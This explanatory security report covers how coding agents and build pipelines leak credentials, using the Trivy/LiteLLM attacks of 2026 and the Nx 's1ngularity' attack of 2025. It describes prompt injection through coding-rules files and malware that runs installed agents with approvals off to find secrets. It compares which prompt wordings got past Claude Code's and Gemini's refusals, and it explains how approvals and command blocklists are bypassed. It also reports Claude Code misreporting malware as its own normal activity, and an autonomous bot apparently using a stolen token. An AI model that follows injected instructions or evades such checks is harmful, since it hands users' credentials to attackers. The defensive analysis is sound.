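# How AI agents that install packages and run shell commands expose build and cloud credentials

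## How agents and build pipelines come to hold credentials

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the output to choose its next step. Many of those commands download and run code that strangers wrote. The same process can usually also access credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that services accept as proof of identity.

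Even before agents, any developer or automated build server that installed a package ran strangers' code on a machine that held credentials. With an agent, a model picks the command, often with nobody watching. A bad package can do serious damage in either case. In March 2026, a malicious release of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, sent cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets to an attacker's server, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*.

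### The agent, its harness and the pipeline

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent harness is the program that runs the model's commands, sets its permissions and returns the results to it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, one of which runs commands in a shell, the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, has the same structure. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it can run any command the user could, including package managers.

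A package manager downloads published libraries, called packages, from a public store called a registry and puts them where a project can use them. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, and Python developers use pip, which downloads packages from a registry called PyPI.

A continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline is a series of automated steps that build, test and release software when its code changes. Its jobs run on a machine or container called a pipeline runner. A typical job copies the project's code, installs its dependencies and runs its tests. A release job then needs credentials to publish a package or update a live service. Agents also work inside pipelines, where the harness is another program on the runner.

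### One install, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add charts to a web page. The model outputs a command to install a charting library. At least four processes then start, each launched by the one before it.

By default, the operating system gives each new process a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named text values such as the list of folders to search for programs or, often, an API key. The new process runs as the same user, so it can read and write the same files, and it can reach the same network addresses. A parent can pass on less, but only if someone sets it up to do so.

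The harness starts the agent's shell and can pass environment variables to it. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code inherits the variables of the terminal it was launched from and passes them to the programs it starts. Codex can be set to pass fewer, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes modes that pass no variables or only a basic set, as well as a filter that drops any variable with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in its name. In *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, Vaughan (2026) recommends more patterns for the filter, including PGPASSWORD, DATABASE_URL and REDIS_URL. A filter on names can miss credentials because a database address often contains a password, which the variable's name doesn't indicate. Trimming variables also doesn't remove credentials stored in files. Even the basic set that Vaughan recommends includes HOME, the path to the user's own folder, where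 most key files are.

The shell then starts the package manager, which inherits everything the shell had and may also read a registry token from its own settings file. A project normally lists its dependencies with version ranges, such as any 4.x release from 4.2 onward, and the manager chooses a release that fits. It repeats this for the packages that the charting library depends on, then for their dependencies, so one requested package can bring in dozens that the developer has never heard of.

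A lockfile makes later installs repeatable by fixing the exact version, and usually the hash, of every dependency. It can't help much with a package being added for the first time, because it has no entry for that package yet and the package manager installs what the registry offers at that moment. NHI Mgmt Group points out that a version range that looked safe in review can resolve to a malicious release as soon as an attacker publishes one.

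#### Code that runs at install

Until the summer of 2026, npm by default ran install scripts from every package in the tree, executing their code during installation, before anyone used the package. npm's *scripts* lists the order in which they run (preinstall, install, postinstall) and explains that npm passes each script to a fresh shell, which starts with the inherited environment variables and a few more that npm adds. If someone runs npm as root, npm runs the scripts as the owner of the working directory instead. This helps on a shared server, but in a container where root owns the directory, the scripts still run as root.

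GitHub's review of recent attacks explains that attackers favour install scripts because they get the credentials at once, instead of waiting for someone to run the package. GitHub owns npm and released npm 12 in July 2026. The new version no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. It also refuses dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or a web address. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm added the Git rule because a Git dependency could carry a settings file that replaced Git with a different program, and so run code even with scripts turned off. The rival package manager pnpm had already disabled dependency scripts in January 2025, according to Stéphane Robert's check of the registry's timestamps.

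In Python, a package can come as a wheel, which pip only unpacks, or as a source distribution, which pip has to build. Building runs the package's own code with the user's permissions, so that code can read the user's SSH keys. Newer projects build in an isolated environment, but this only separates the build's dependencies from the project's, and the Handbook warns that it is not a sandbox. pip's *Secure installs* says that pip's default behaviour "involves running arbitrary code from distributions" and describes options to accept only wheels or only files with a known hash.

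#### Code that runs later

Installing a package from a wheel skips only the build step. Python still executes the package's top-level code when a program imports it. In April 2026, two malicious releases of lightning, a machine-learning library, used this to start a background thread that ran the attacker's code while the import finished normally.

Python also has start-up files. When the interpreter starts, it reads every .pth file in the folder of installed packages and executes any line that begins with "import", even if nobody imports the package that added the file. The LiteLLM release used such a file, so the theft began the next time anyone on the machine started Python. A package can get a similar effect by installing a module named sitecustomize or usercustomize, which Python loads at start-up if it finds it.

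Python's developers have begun to close the .pth route. In *PEP 829*, Warsaw (2026) proposed replacing the executable lines with named functions that are easier to audit, and Python 3.15 introduces the new format. Versions up to 3.17 will still run most of the old lines, according to the Handbook's timetable. Warsaw concedes that a malicious package can use the new format too, and Python's Steering Council, when it accepted the proposal, judged that the changes "do not materially alter the broader threat model".

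For an agent, install time and import time are often close together. Once it has installed the charting library, the agent writes code that uses it and runs the tests, which import the library perhaps a minute after the install. npm 12 removes the quickest route to execution and stops malware in packages that nobody goes on to use. But agents rarely install packages they don't use, so malware can still run at import.

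### Where the credentials sit

By the end of this chain, the package's code can read whatever the developer or the runner can read, which varies by machine.

| Where the process runs | Credential and its usual place | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Private SSH keys, in the user's .ssh folder | Servers and code repositories that accept the key |
| | Cloud keys, in environment variables or in the settings folders of the cloud providers' tools | The developer's cloud accounts |
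| | Registry tokens, in the settings files of npm or Python's upload tools | New releases of the developer's packages |
| | GitHub tokens, in the store that Git or GitHub's command-line tool uses | Private code, and the right to change it |
| | Passwords and API keys, in a project's .env file | Databases and paid services |
| | Cluster logins, in the user's .kube folder | Kubernetes clusters |
| | The harness's own key or login for its model | The account with the model's provider |
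| Pipeline runner | Secrets that the pipeline's settings give to a job, often as environment variables | Whatever the job deploys or publishes |
| | The token that GitHub issues to each job | The repository, within the job's permissions |
| | The right to request an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of which job is running | Temporary access to a cloud account or registry |
| Cloud machine | Temporary credentials from the metadata service, a local network address | Everything the machine's assigned role allows |
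| Kubernetes container | Service account token, in a file inside the container | The cluster's control interface |
| | Application secrets, as files or environment variables | The application's databases and outside services |

A passphrase can protect an SSH key, and the operating system's keychain can hold a token. But developers unlock their keys to work, and once the SSH helper program has an unlocked key in memory, other programs run by the same user can generally log in with it without reading the key file.

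A program on a cloud machine can get credentials from the metadata service without reading a file or variable. It sends a request to a fixed local address and receives credentials for the role that an administrator assigned to the machine. The program needs no password because running on the machine is enough to authorize it. Amazon's newer version of the service requires the caller to fetch a session token first, which blocks many attacks in which an outsider gets a web application to forward a request to the service. Code already running on the machine can still fetch that token.

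Many companies use Kubernetes to run containers, which are isolated packages of software, across a group of machines called a cluster. By default, Kubernetes places a service account token in each container so that the software inside can call the cluster's control interface. The token gives very little access unless the account has been granted further permissions. If an administrator has let the account read the cluster's stored secrets, anyone with the token can use it to obtain many more credentials. A container may also be able to reach the metadata service of the machine it runs on.

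An agent on a personal laptop has the same permissions as its user, so all the laptop rows apply to it. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) draw attention to the key the harness needs to call the model, which an agent under hostile influence could send to a third party. They conclude that the key must not exist anywhere the agent can move freely. This is the idea behind a credential broker, a separate process that holds the secret and makes requests on the agent's behalf.

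### Three ways in

A malicious package is the attack route that agents share most fully with pipelines. An attacker takes over a maintainer's account, or publishes a package under a plausible name, and waits for installs. The attack works whether a person, a pipeline or an agent runs the install command. Vyskočil and colleagues cite the March 2026 attack on Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests whose earlier versions had been trustworthy.

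An attacker can also compromise the software that the agent is built from. A harness has its own dependencies, like any other program, and LiteLLM is a popular component of agents. Malicious code in such a component runs inside the harness or beside it, possibly before the model receives any input. The harness doesn't ask permission to run this code, because the model didn't request it as a command. A sandbox around the agent's commands may not cover every part of the agent either. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers that the user has connected have to enforce their own limits.

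The remaining route is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in material it reads as if its user had written them. The model receives the user's request, the project's files and the output of commands as one stream of tokens, with no dependable boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can therefore use a note in a README file or a bug report to tell the agent to install a particular package, and the agent then fetches the attacker's code by itself. The attacker can also ask for the credentials directly, without using a malicious package.

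Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, measured how often this worked. They planted 314 different instructions in files of coding rules, which assistants read for a project's conventions. They then gave two assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, normal tasks in five real codebases and recorded which commands ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. Those were 2025 versions of the assistants, on models that are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of today's rates. One observation about how an assistant searches is probably less dated. When an injected instruction asked for cloud credentials, the assistant began searching the whole disk, found that inefficient and narrowed the search to the user's home folder. An agent with a general instruction can work through something like the table above on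 its own, whereas fixed malware has to carry a list of places to look.

### What an approval covers

Many harnesses can ask the user to approve a command before running it, but approving an install command doesn't verify that the package is safe. The user sees only the package manager, the package name and perhaps a version. The code has not been downloaded yet, and the package manager has not chosen the versions of the dependencies, which the command doesn't name either. To inspect the code, someone would have to download the package and all its dependencies without running any of them, then read them. Reading the public source repository is not quite a substitute, because what a maintainer uploads to the registry can differ from it.

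A program that reviews commands faces the same difficulty if the command is all it sees. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, instead of asking the user each time. The classifier might well catch a command that copies a key file to an unknown server, but a command to install a package that has become malicious since yesterday looks like any other install command.

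Standing permissions widen the gap between what a user approves and what actually runs. Anthropic's guide gives a project's test command as an example of a trusted command a user might allow in advance. That command runs whatever is in the test script, plus any code that the packages loaded by the tests execute on import. The agent may have edited the script or added those packages a moment earlier.

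npm 12 does put a real question in front of the user, namely which packages may run install scripts. The answers go into package.json, the file that also lists the project's dependencies, and an agent that can edit the project can edit that file. If a build fails because npm blocked a script that the package really needed, approving the script is the obvious fix, and the agent can run the approving command itself unless its harness forbids it.

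Vyskočil and colleagues expect that most developers who have to confirm every step will eventually choose "allow all", though this is their judgement and they give no figures for it. They are also doubtful about lists of forbidden commands, and mention reports of agents that were barred from using git but reached the same functions through a Python script.

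## Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026: from a trusted scanner to cloud and Kubernetes credentials

The malicious LiteLLM release came at the end of a series of thefts that had begun a month earlier with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks code and container images for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, and thousands of projects run it in their pipelines. An attacker got into Trivy's own pipeline and altered the scanner to steal secrets from its users' pipelines. One of those secrets was LiteLLM's publishing token, which let the attacker send malware to people who installed LiteLLM.

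### Who took the first token

Trivy's GitHub repository had an automated check that ran whenever someone opened a pull request (a proposed code change). Anyone can open one on a public project, so GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets from checks on outsiders' pull requests. Trivy's check used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which makes those secrets available. This is safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code, but Trivy's job fetched the proposed version and ran part of it.

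On 27 February 2026, according to BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418*, a GitHub account of that name exploited the check. Its pull request changed the step that sets up the Go programming language so that it also downloaded a script. The script read the memory of the process running the job, picked out the secrets and sent them to a web address the attacker had created that night. The last delivery arrived about nine minutes after the attacker triggered the job. BoostSecurity, which makes tools for finding such flaws, had found this flaw in a scan the previous November.

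The leaked token belonged to aqua-bot, an account Aqua used for automation. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) counts at least 33 workflows across the company's repositories that relied on it. Stealing the token from one minor check therefore gave the attacker much more access than that check needed.

The security researcher ramimac (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, classes the widely repeated story that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false, citing Aqua's later post-mortem, which found that the bot's behaviour differed from the other activity. Hackerbot-claw was an automated GitHub account that described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, argues that the bot was responsible. The bot's own pull request ran in the same Trivy check at 03:28 UTC on 28 February, and 19 minutes later someone used the token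 to push a commit under the bot's name. But MegaGame10418 had run its script there a day earlier. A Trivy maintainer thought at first that one attacker was behind both accounts.

The bot ran code where it could read the token, and the bot or its operator apparently used the token, so the bot probably had a copy. But it wasn't the first to take one, and no public evidence links it to the attack that followed in March.

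### A clean-up that left a way back

On 28 February, someone used the stolen access to make Trivy's repository private, delete its releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and upload a suspicious VS Code extension. Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced credentials.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attacker kept some access through credentials that still worked after Aqua had replaced others. It is less clear which credentials these were. Proulx first wrote that Aqua had never replaced the aqua-bot token, then withdrew the claim. Six scheduled jobs that depended on the token had failed in a row between 28 February and 1 March and then recovered, as one would expect if Aqua had replaced it.

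The attacker may have regained access because Aqua replaced its credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once. According to the public vulnerability record, as given in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the attacker could have used a credential that was still valid to steal the new ones. A pipeline job receives whatever secret the project has stored at that moment, so anyone who can still alter a job can make it send them the replacement. The attacker returned on 19 March and again on 22 March, three days after Aqua thought it had contained the second break-in. The Trivy team reset every credential only later, as itaysk (2026) reported in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, which also included an apology.

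### Tags that move

GitHub pipelines use ready-made steps called actions, which are stored in other people's repositories. The pipeline's settings name an action and usually a version tag, and the runner fetches the action when a job starts. Aqua publishes trivy-action, which runs Trivy, and setup-trivy, which installs it.

A Git tag is a label that points to a commit, a saved state of the project. By default, anyone with write access can move a tag to a different commit, even though it looks like a fixed version number. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker moved nearly all of trivy-action's tags and all seven of setup-trivy's to commits that contained malware. More than 10,000 workflows referred to trivy-action. Those that used a moved tag ran the attacker's code at their next job, although their owners had changed nothing and had no update to review.

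The attacker also made each malicious commit look like an old change by a familiar maintainer. According to an analysis by the security company Socket that Aqua reproduces, each one contained Trivy's latest code with one script replaced, and carried the author, dates and message of the commit the tag had previously pointed to. A closer look would have shown that GitHub's signature was missing and that a commit dated 2021 followed one from March 2026. Proulx adds that moving a tag produces no entry in the public archive of GitHub events, so monitoring based on that archive did not detect the change either.

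Accounts differ by one on how many trivy-action tags were moved. Microsoft and the vulnerability record give 76 of 77. Proulx, following Socket, gives 75 of 76. Aqua's page has both figures, with the lower one in passages taken from Socket. In every account, only one tag, 0.35.0, was not moved, so the two counts probably come from lists that differ by a single tag.

Aqua gives two reasons why 0.35.0 escaped. The first is that it had the protection of GitHub's immutable releases, which are meant to prevent later changes. The second is that its tag already pointed to the code the attacker used to build the forgeries, and changing the latest release would have attracted attention. Which reason is right matters to anyone who plans to rely on immutable releases. Aqua advises against trusting the "Immutable" badge, because GitHub also showed it beside the poisoned tags. The attacker may have moved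 those tags first and then locked them.

#### What pinning to a commit changes

A pipeline can refer to an action by its commit hash instead of a tag. Git computes the hash from the commit's files, message, dates and parent, so any change to the commit produces a different hash. A workflow that had pinned trivy-action to a good commit before 19 March kept running that commit when the tags moved. This protects actions much as a lockfile protects packages. In both cases, security fixes no longer arrive automatically, and someone has to approve each update.

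Pinning an action to a commit doesn't cover anything the action downloads by version or tag when it runs. It also doesn't ensure that the pinned commit is safe. The attacker exploited this second gap to produce an infected release of Trivy itself.

The release started with a new tag, v0.69.4, on a commit that belonged to no branch and carried the forged name of a real Trivy maintainer. The commit changed only the instructions for building a release. One change pinned GitHub's standard action for fetching source code to the hash of the attacker's own commit. This looked like good practice, and the commit message described it as a pinning fix. GitHub stores a repository's commits together with those of its forks (copies made by other users), so a commit pushed to a fork can appear to belong to the original.

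When Trivy's pipeline ran, the false action downloaded altered source files from a domain that imitated Aqua's. The pipeline compiled them and used Trivy's own credentials to publish the resulting programs on GitHub and three container registries. Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, also picked up the new version but distributed a clean program, because it compiled the code in the repository, which never contained the altered files. Someone who checked the repository's code before installing the release would have found nothing wrong.

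Aqua withdrew the infected program within about three and a half hours. The altered trivy-action remained a risk for roughly twelve hours, until 05:40 UTC the next day. Aqua found no sign that its commercial product was affected, since that product incorporates open-source releases only after a delay and a security review.

### What the malware collected from pipeline runners

The script in the altered actions stole credentials before running the real scan, so jobs finished with the output their owners expected. It used different methods to steal credentials depending on where they were.

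On GitHub-hosted runners, the script read the runner's memory. A pipeline can give a secret to a single step, such as the one that publishes a package, so that it doesn't appear in the scanning step's environment variables. But the runner's worker process keeps the job's secrets in memory because it has to pass them to the steps. GitHub's Linux runners let any step act as administrator without a password, and an administrator can read another process's memory. The script could then find the secrets by searching for their recognisable format. Restricting a secret to one step therefore didn't protect it from other steps in the same job. Moving the publishing step into a separate job, on its own runner, would have kept its secret out of the memory the script could read.

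On self-hosted runners, which companies operate themselves, the malware searched more than 50 locations on disk, including those for SSH keys, cloud logins, registry tokens, database passwords, infrastructure configuration files and cryptocurrency wallets. Microsoft observed the attack on such runners and found that the malware also copied every environment variable. It used an environment variable to find the file containing the Google Cloud key.

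Some of the credentials were never on the runner's disk. On Amazon's cloud, the malware requested the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service and also tried a second address that serves containers. In Kubernetes, it copied the service account token from its file in the container, then tried to list all the secrets in every namespace, the divisions that keep teams or applications apart within a cluster. The secrets it could list depended on the account's permissions.

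The malware encrypted what it found so that only the attacker could read it, then sent it to the imitation domain. If the upload failed in an altered action and a suitable GitHub token was available, the malware created a public repository in the victim's account and left the encrypted file there for the attacker to collect. The infected Trivy program behaved similarly, but on a developer's machine it also installed a small program that kept checking for further instructions.

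### From a scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, it didn't pin the scanner to a specific version, and the infected copy stole the token the project used to publish to PyPI. PyPI's security advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, also traces the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up by the company that found the malware, instead attributes them to a scanner from Checkmarx, another security company, but the advisory is better evidence. Attackers did compromise a Checkmarx scanner on 23 March, and part of the LiteLLM malware used a domain that imitated Checkmarx's name, which may explain the mix-up.

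A token of this kind works from any computer until someone revokes it. On 24 March, five days after the Trivy attack, the attacker used the token to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, neither of which had a matching release on GitHub.

The group behind both attacks calls itself TeamPCP. It emerged in late 2025, and ramimac describes it as a mixture of botnet operator, data-leak crew and seller of access to other criminals. The malware on self-hosted runners contained the group's name. Aqua acknowledges that anyone could have put it there, but the Trivy and LiteLLM malware also share an unusual archive name, tpcp.tar.gz. Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the malware in three Python packages, LiteLLM, Xinference and elementary-data, contained the same contact address for the operators. The group attacked elementary-data in April through the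 project's own release pipeline. Trend Micro has medium to high confidence that one cluster carried out these attacks, but low confidence about who the people are. ramimac lists two alleged members from Perth whom police arrested in August 2026.

#### Two releases with different triggers

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC. The attacker had hidden malicious code in LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests from many applications to different model providers. The code ran only when a program imported the proxy, so it did not run for someone who used LiteLLM just to call a model from their own code.

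Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added litellm_init.pth, the start-up file described earlier, so the code could now run without anyone importing the proxy or any other part of LiteLLM. Any test run, formatting tool or unrelated script that used the same Python environment would trigger it.

FutureSearch's follow-up seems to go slightly too far in arguing that, because pip itself runs on Python, installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the code. pip's interpreter reads the start-up files before pip writes the new one, so the code normally doesn't run until the next Python process starts. In a pipeline that installs packages and then runs tests, that may be a few seconds later. But an image that someone built but never ran could contain the file without anything having been stolen.

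### From one container to every node

The LiteLLM malware collected much the same credentials as the Trivy malware. It could also spread through Kubernetes, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes. If the malware found a service account token, it used the token to request the secrets in every namespace from the cluster's control interface. These secrets can include passwords and keys for applications unrelated to LiteLLM.

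The malware then used the control interface to start a new pod on each node, or machine, in the cluster. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts as a unit. The new pods were privileged, so Kubernetes turned off most of the isolation between their containers and the machine. Each pod also mounted the node's disk. This meant the malware could write a backdoor onto the machine and register it as a service that would keep running even if someone deleted the infected LiteLLM container and the new pods.

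The malware uses a valid token to have the cluster start less confined containers, while the original container stays as confined as before, so none of this requires a flaw in Kubernetes. Someone who controls a node can usually read the files of the other pods there, including their service account tokens, and can often obtain the node's cloud credentials. One of those tokens may have wider permissions than the malware's original token.

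The attempt fails if the service account has only its default permissions. Reading secrets and creating pods require separate permissions, so an account may be able to do only one of them. A cluster can refuse privileged pods, and a container that doesn't need the control interface can run without a token. The attacker placed the new pods in kube-system, the namespace for Kubernetes' own components, where privileged pods are common and administrators often relax the rules against them. FutureSearch describes what the code tried to do but doesn't say how many clusters it worked on.

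### A tool server that Cursor started

FutureSearch makes research software and uses LiteLLM to call models from different providers. One of its engineers, Callum McMahon, found the malware because his laptop froze. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* is his account of how the malware got onto the laptop, and it shows that an agent tool was involved.

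Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Like many harnesses, it can connect the agent to outside tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools in a standard format called the Model Context Protocol. McMahon had one of FutureSearch's own MCP servers configured, which the company had mostly stopped using. Cursor loaded it automatically through uvx, a utility that downloads a Python program with its dependencies and runs it. The server listed LiteLLM as a dependency without fixing a version, so uvx fetched the newest release, which the attacker had uploaded minutes earlier. The malware ran as soon as Python started up to run the server.

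The LiteLLM release came to light after an agent's tool server pulled it in as an indirect dependency, but no model chose the package. McMahon says explicitly that the attack involved no prompt injection or trickery of a language model. Something similar would have happened if he had started the server by hand. In the agent setup, the start was automatic. While preparing its tools, the harness launched a program that downloaded new code, and there was no install command for a model to propose or for McMahon to approve. Cursor displayed a request for network access, but the machine was already freezing by then.

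A bug in the malware caused the freeze. Its start-up file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until about 11,000 processes were running. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that the theft would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this mistake. McMahon asked Claude Code to investigate. At first it saw the start of the encoded text in a process list and wrongly insisted that this was its own usual way of running commands. After more questioning, it found the package in uvx's download cache, and within two minutes it had reproduced the infection in a container.

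McMahon reported the package to PyPI and to LiteLLM's maintainers. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* records that bots then flooded the public discussion on GitHub and someone used a maintainer's compromised account to close it. The attackers had used the same tactic against Trivy's users. FutureSearch has since moved its tools to a server it runs, so a bad dependency in them no longer runs on users' laptops.

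### Downloads, exposed systems and confirmed thefts

According to FutureSearch, PyPI quarantined the package at 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first malicious upload. Integrity360 says FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, but this conflicts with the quarantine time, since PyPI acted on FutureSearch's report. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that LiteLLM told users to treat anything installed up to 16:00 as suspect. That is a cautious limit, about half an hour after PyPI made the package available again without the malicious versions.

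FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in PyPI's logs for those 46 minutes, including 32,464 of version 1.82.8. If the quarantine actually came later, the count is too low. LiteLLM normally has about 3 million downloads a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), or an average of about 96,000 every 46 minutes. By that rough comparison, downloads of the malicious versions equaled about half the usual total.

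Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. A pipeline that runs ten times downloads the package ten times, while a company that keeps its own copies of packages may download it once and install it on many machines. FutureSearch's estimate has the same weakness because it treats the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as 23,142 infected environments. Not every download of 1.82.7 led to an infection either, because the malicious code ran only if a program imported the proxy.

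FutureSearch's dependency figures are more useful for judging who was exposed. It found that 2,337 PyPI packages depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version ranges that allowed the malicious versions. A project with an older lockfile was safe if nobody regenerated the file during the attack. But a library's lockfile doesn't protect people who install the library, because their package manager uses the library's published version range. McMahon's laptop was exposed in roughly this way.

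Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* repeats an estimate that the Trivy attack affected at least 1,000 business environments. The security company StepSecurity made a narrower count by checking pipeline runs in 767 public repositories. According to daily.dev's summary, 45 had run the compromised code, and 5 of those had exposed secrets such as Amazon keys or registry tokens. The other 40 may still have exposed the temporary token that GitHub gives to each job. The sample is weak evidence about private repositories, where companies keep much of their deployment work.

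Evidence that the attackers used what they stole is harder to find, but there is some. LiteLLM's publishing token is the clearest case. Trend Micro reports that a ransomware group, Vect, began naming victims on 15 April with data attributed to credentials that TeamPCP had stolen. In the same month, TeamPCP used npm tokens from another attack on Checkmarx's scanner to publish a malicious version of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager. The malware in that Checkmarx attack also looked for the settings files of coding agents, including Claude Code's. (LiteLLM suffered a second compromise in October 2026, by way of an agent platform that held an owner's GitHub token.)

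Kudelski Security investigated in detail how the attackers used one Amazon key stolen in the Trivy attack, and ramimac summarises its findings. The attackers first tested that the key worked, then listed users, databases and other resources in all 29 Amazon regions. They went through 24 storage areas, where investigators later found five unprotected private keys. The stolen key also gave them full rights to manage identities, but they created no new accounts and changed no permissions. It is uncertain whether they copied the private keys, because the victim had not turned on logging for access to individual files.

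## Nx, August 2025: malware that used installed coding agents to look for secrets

The LiteLLM theft did not use a language model, but an attacker had tried to use one seven months earlier. On 26 August 2025, malicious releases of Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects, searched for coding agents already on the victim's machine and prompted them to list files that might hold secrets. The attack is known as "s1ngularity", after the GitHub repositories where the stolen data appeared.

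### From a pull request title to a publishing token

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner), the maintainers' post-mortem, traces the theft to an automated check on pull request titles. The check pasted each title into a shell command, so a command written into a title would run. Like Trivy's check, it used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so it ran with the project's permissions.

The team added the check on 21 August, and someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening. The next afternoon, the team removed the check from the main branch. Attackers could still exploit the flaw, according to the maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces. GitHub ran whichever version of the check was on the branch that a pull request targeted, and some old branches still had the faulty one. The maintainers believe the attacker targeted one of those branches.

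They had also thought the check could do little harm, because it had no access to secrets. But GitHub gave the job a token that could write to the repository, because Nx still had an old default setting. GitHub had made read-only access the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories. Protection rules kept the token from changing the main branch, but on 24 August the attacker used it to start the publishing pipeline with an altered script. That pipeline held Nx's npm token, which the script sent to a web address.

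Two days later, the attacker used the npm token to upload 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages in about two hours. Nx's recent releases carried a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and pipeline run behind them, and the malicious ones had none. The maintainers could therefore tell that the releases hadn't come from their pipeline, but npm also installs packages that have no attestation. The npm registry removed most of the malicious versions after about four hours. Two of the smaller packages stayed up until the next morning, nearly 12 hours after their release, according to the advisory's timeline.

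Nx no longer keeps an npm token in its pipeline. It uses trusted publishing, and a person has to approve each release.

### What the install script did

Kurmi (2025) published the full install script in *s1ngularity*. On Windows, the script stopped immediately. On macOS and Linux, it copied the environment variables and then looked for three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. It started each agent it found with a prompt and an option that turned off approval requests, then waited up to 200 seconds for the agent to finish. The prompt was an instruction to save a list of file paths in a text file.

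The malware then used ordinary code to get the user's login token from GitHub's command-line tool, copy npm's settings file and read every file the agents had listed. It used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded everything there, lightly encoded. If it found no GitHub token, the data stayed on the machine. The script also changed the shell's start-up files so that opening a terminal would try to shut the computer down.

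Some victims had no projects that used Nx but had Nx Console, a VS Code editor extension that installed the newest version of Nx when the editor started, just to check its version number. The advisory lists AI agents among the ways a package can get installed without the user intending it, but doesn't include a count of victims reached that way. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), an initial report from the cloud security company, found that the malware often ran on developers' machines through the extension, and sometimes in build pipelines.

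### Four prompts in two hours

The attacker kept rewriting the prompt. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) examined 11 of the 19 malicious versions, found four different prompts, and ran each one on a Mac with Claude Code and Gemini.

| First published (UTC) | What the prompt asked for | Claude Code | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:31 | Files in named folders whose names suggested cryptocurrency wallets, keys or passwords | Refused every time | Worked every time |
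| 26 August, 23:54 | Many kinds of text file, supposedly for an authorised security test | Worked every time | Worked about half the time |
| 27 August, 00:17 | Configuration and other text files, with no mention of security | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Never worked |
| 27 August, 00:37 | Configuration files on a Linux system, leaving out source code | Worked about half the time | Worked about half the time |

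McCarty suspects that the attacker was testing the prompts on real victims. That seems plausible, since the attacker could see which prompts were failing by reading the agents' replies in the public uploads.

These success rates come from tests on one machine about three weeks after the attack, and most are based on a handful of runs. "Worked" means only that the agent produced a list. The second prompt asked for README and licence files as well as settings, and Claude Code's list for it had 181,071 entries.

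Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* partly contradicts the tests. Wiz found that mentioning penetration testing in the second prompt led to refusals, but McCarty's copy of Claude Code accepted that prompt and refused the one about wallets. Wiz examined replies from many victims' machines, so its finding is probably better evidence of what happened in the attack, although Wiz doesn't give a refusal rate for each prompt.

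### How often the agents complied

Wiz found that about half of the victims had at least one of the three agents. Most of those had Claude Code, while roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Q. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked credentials, found an agent on only a third of the affected systems.

Claude refused in almost a quarter of the attempts Wiz studied. Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But Gemini normally restricts itself to the folder it is working in, even with approvals off, which stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Other attempts failed for reasons such as an account with no credit left or a failed login.

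Many agents that complied searched only the folder containing Nx and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. npm runs an install script from the package's own folder, so the agents started there.

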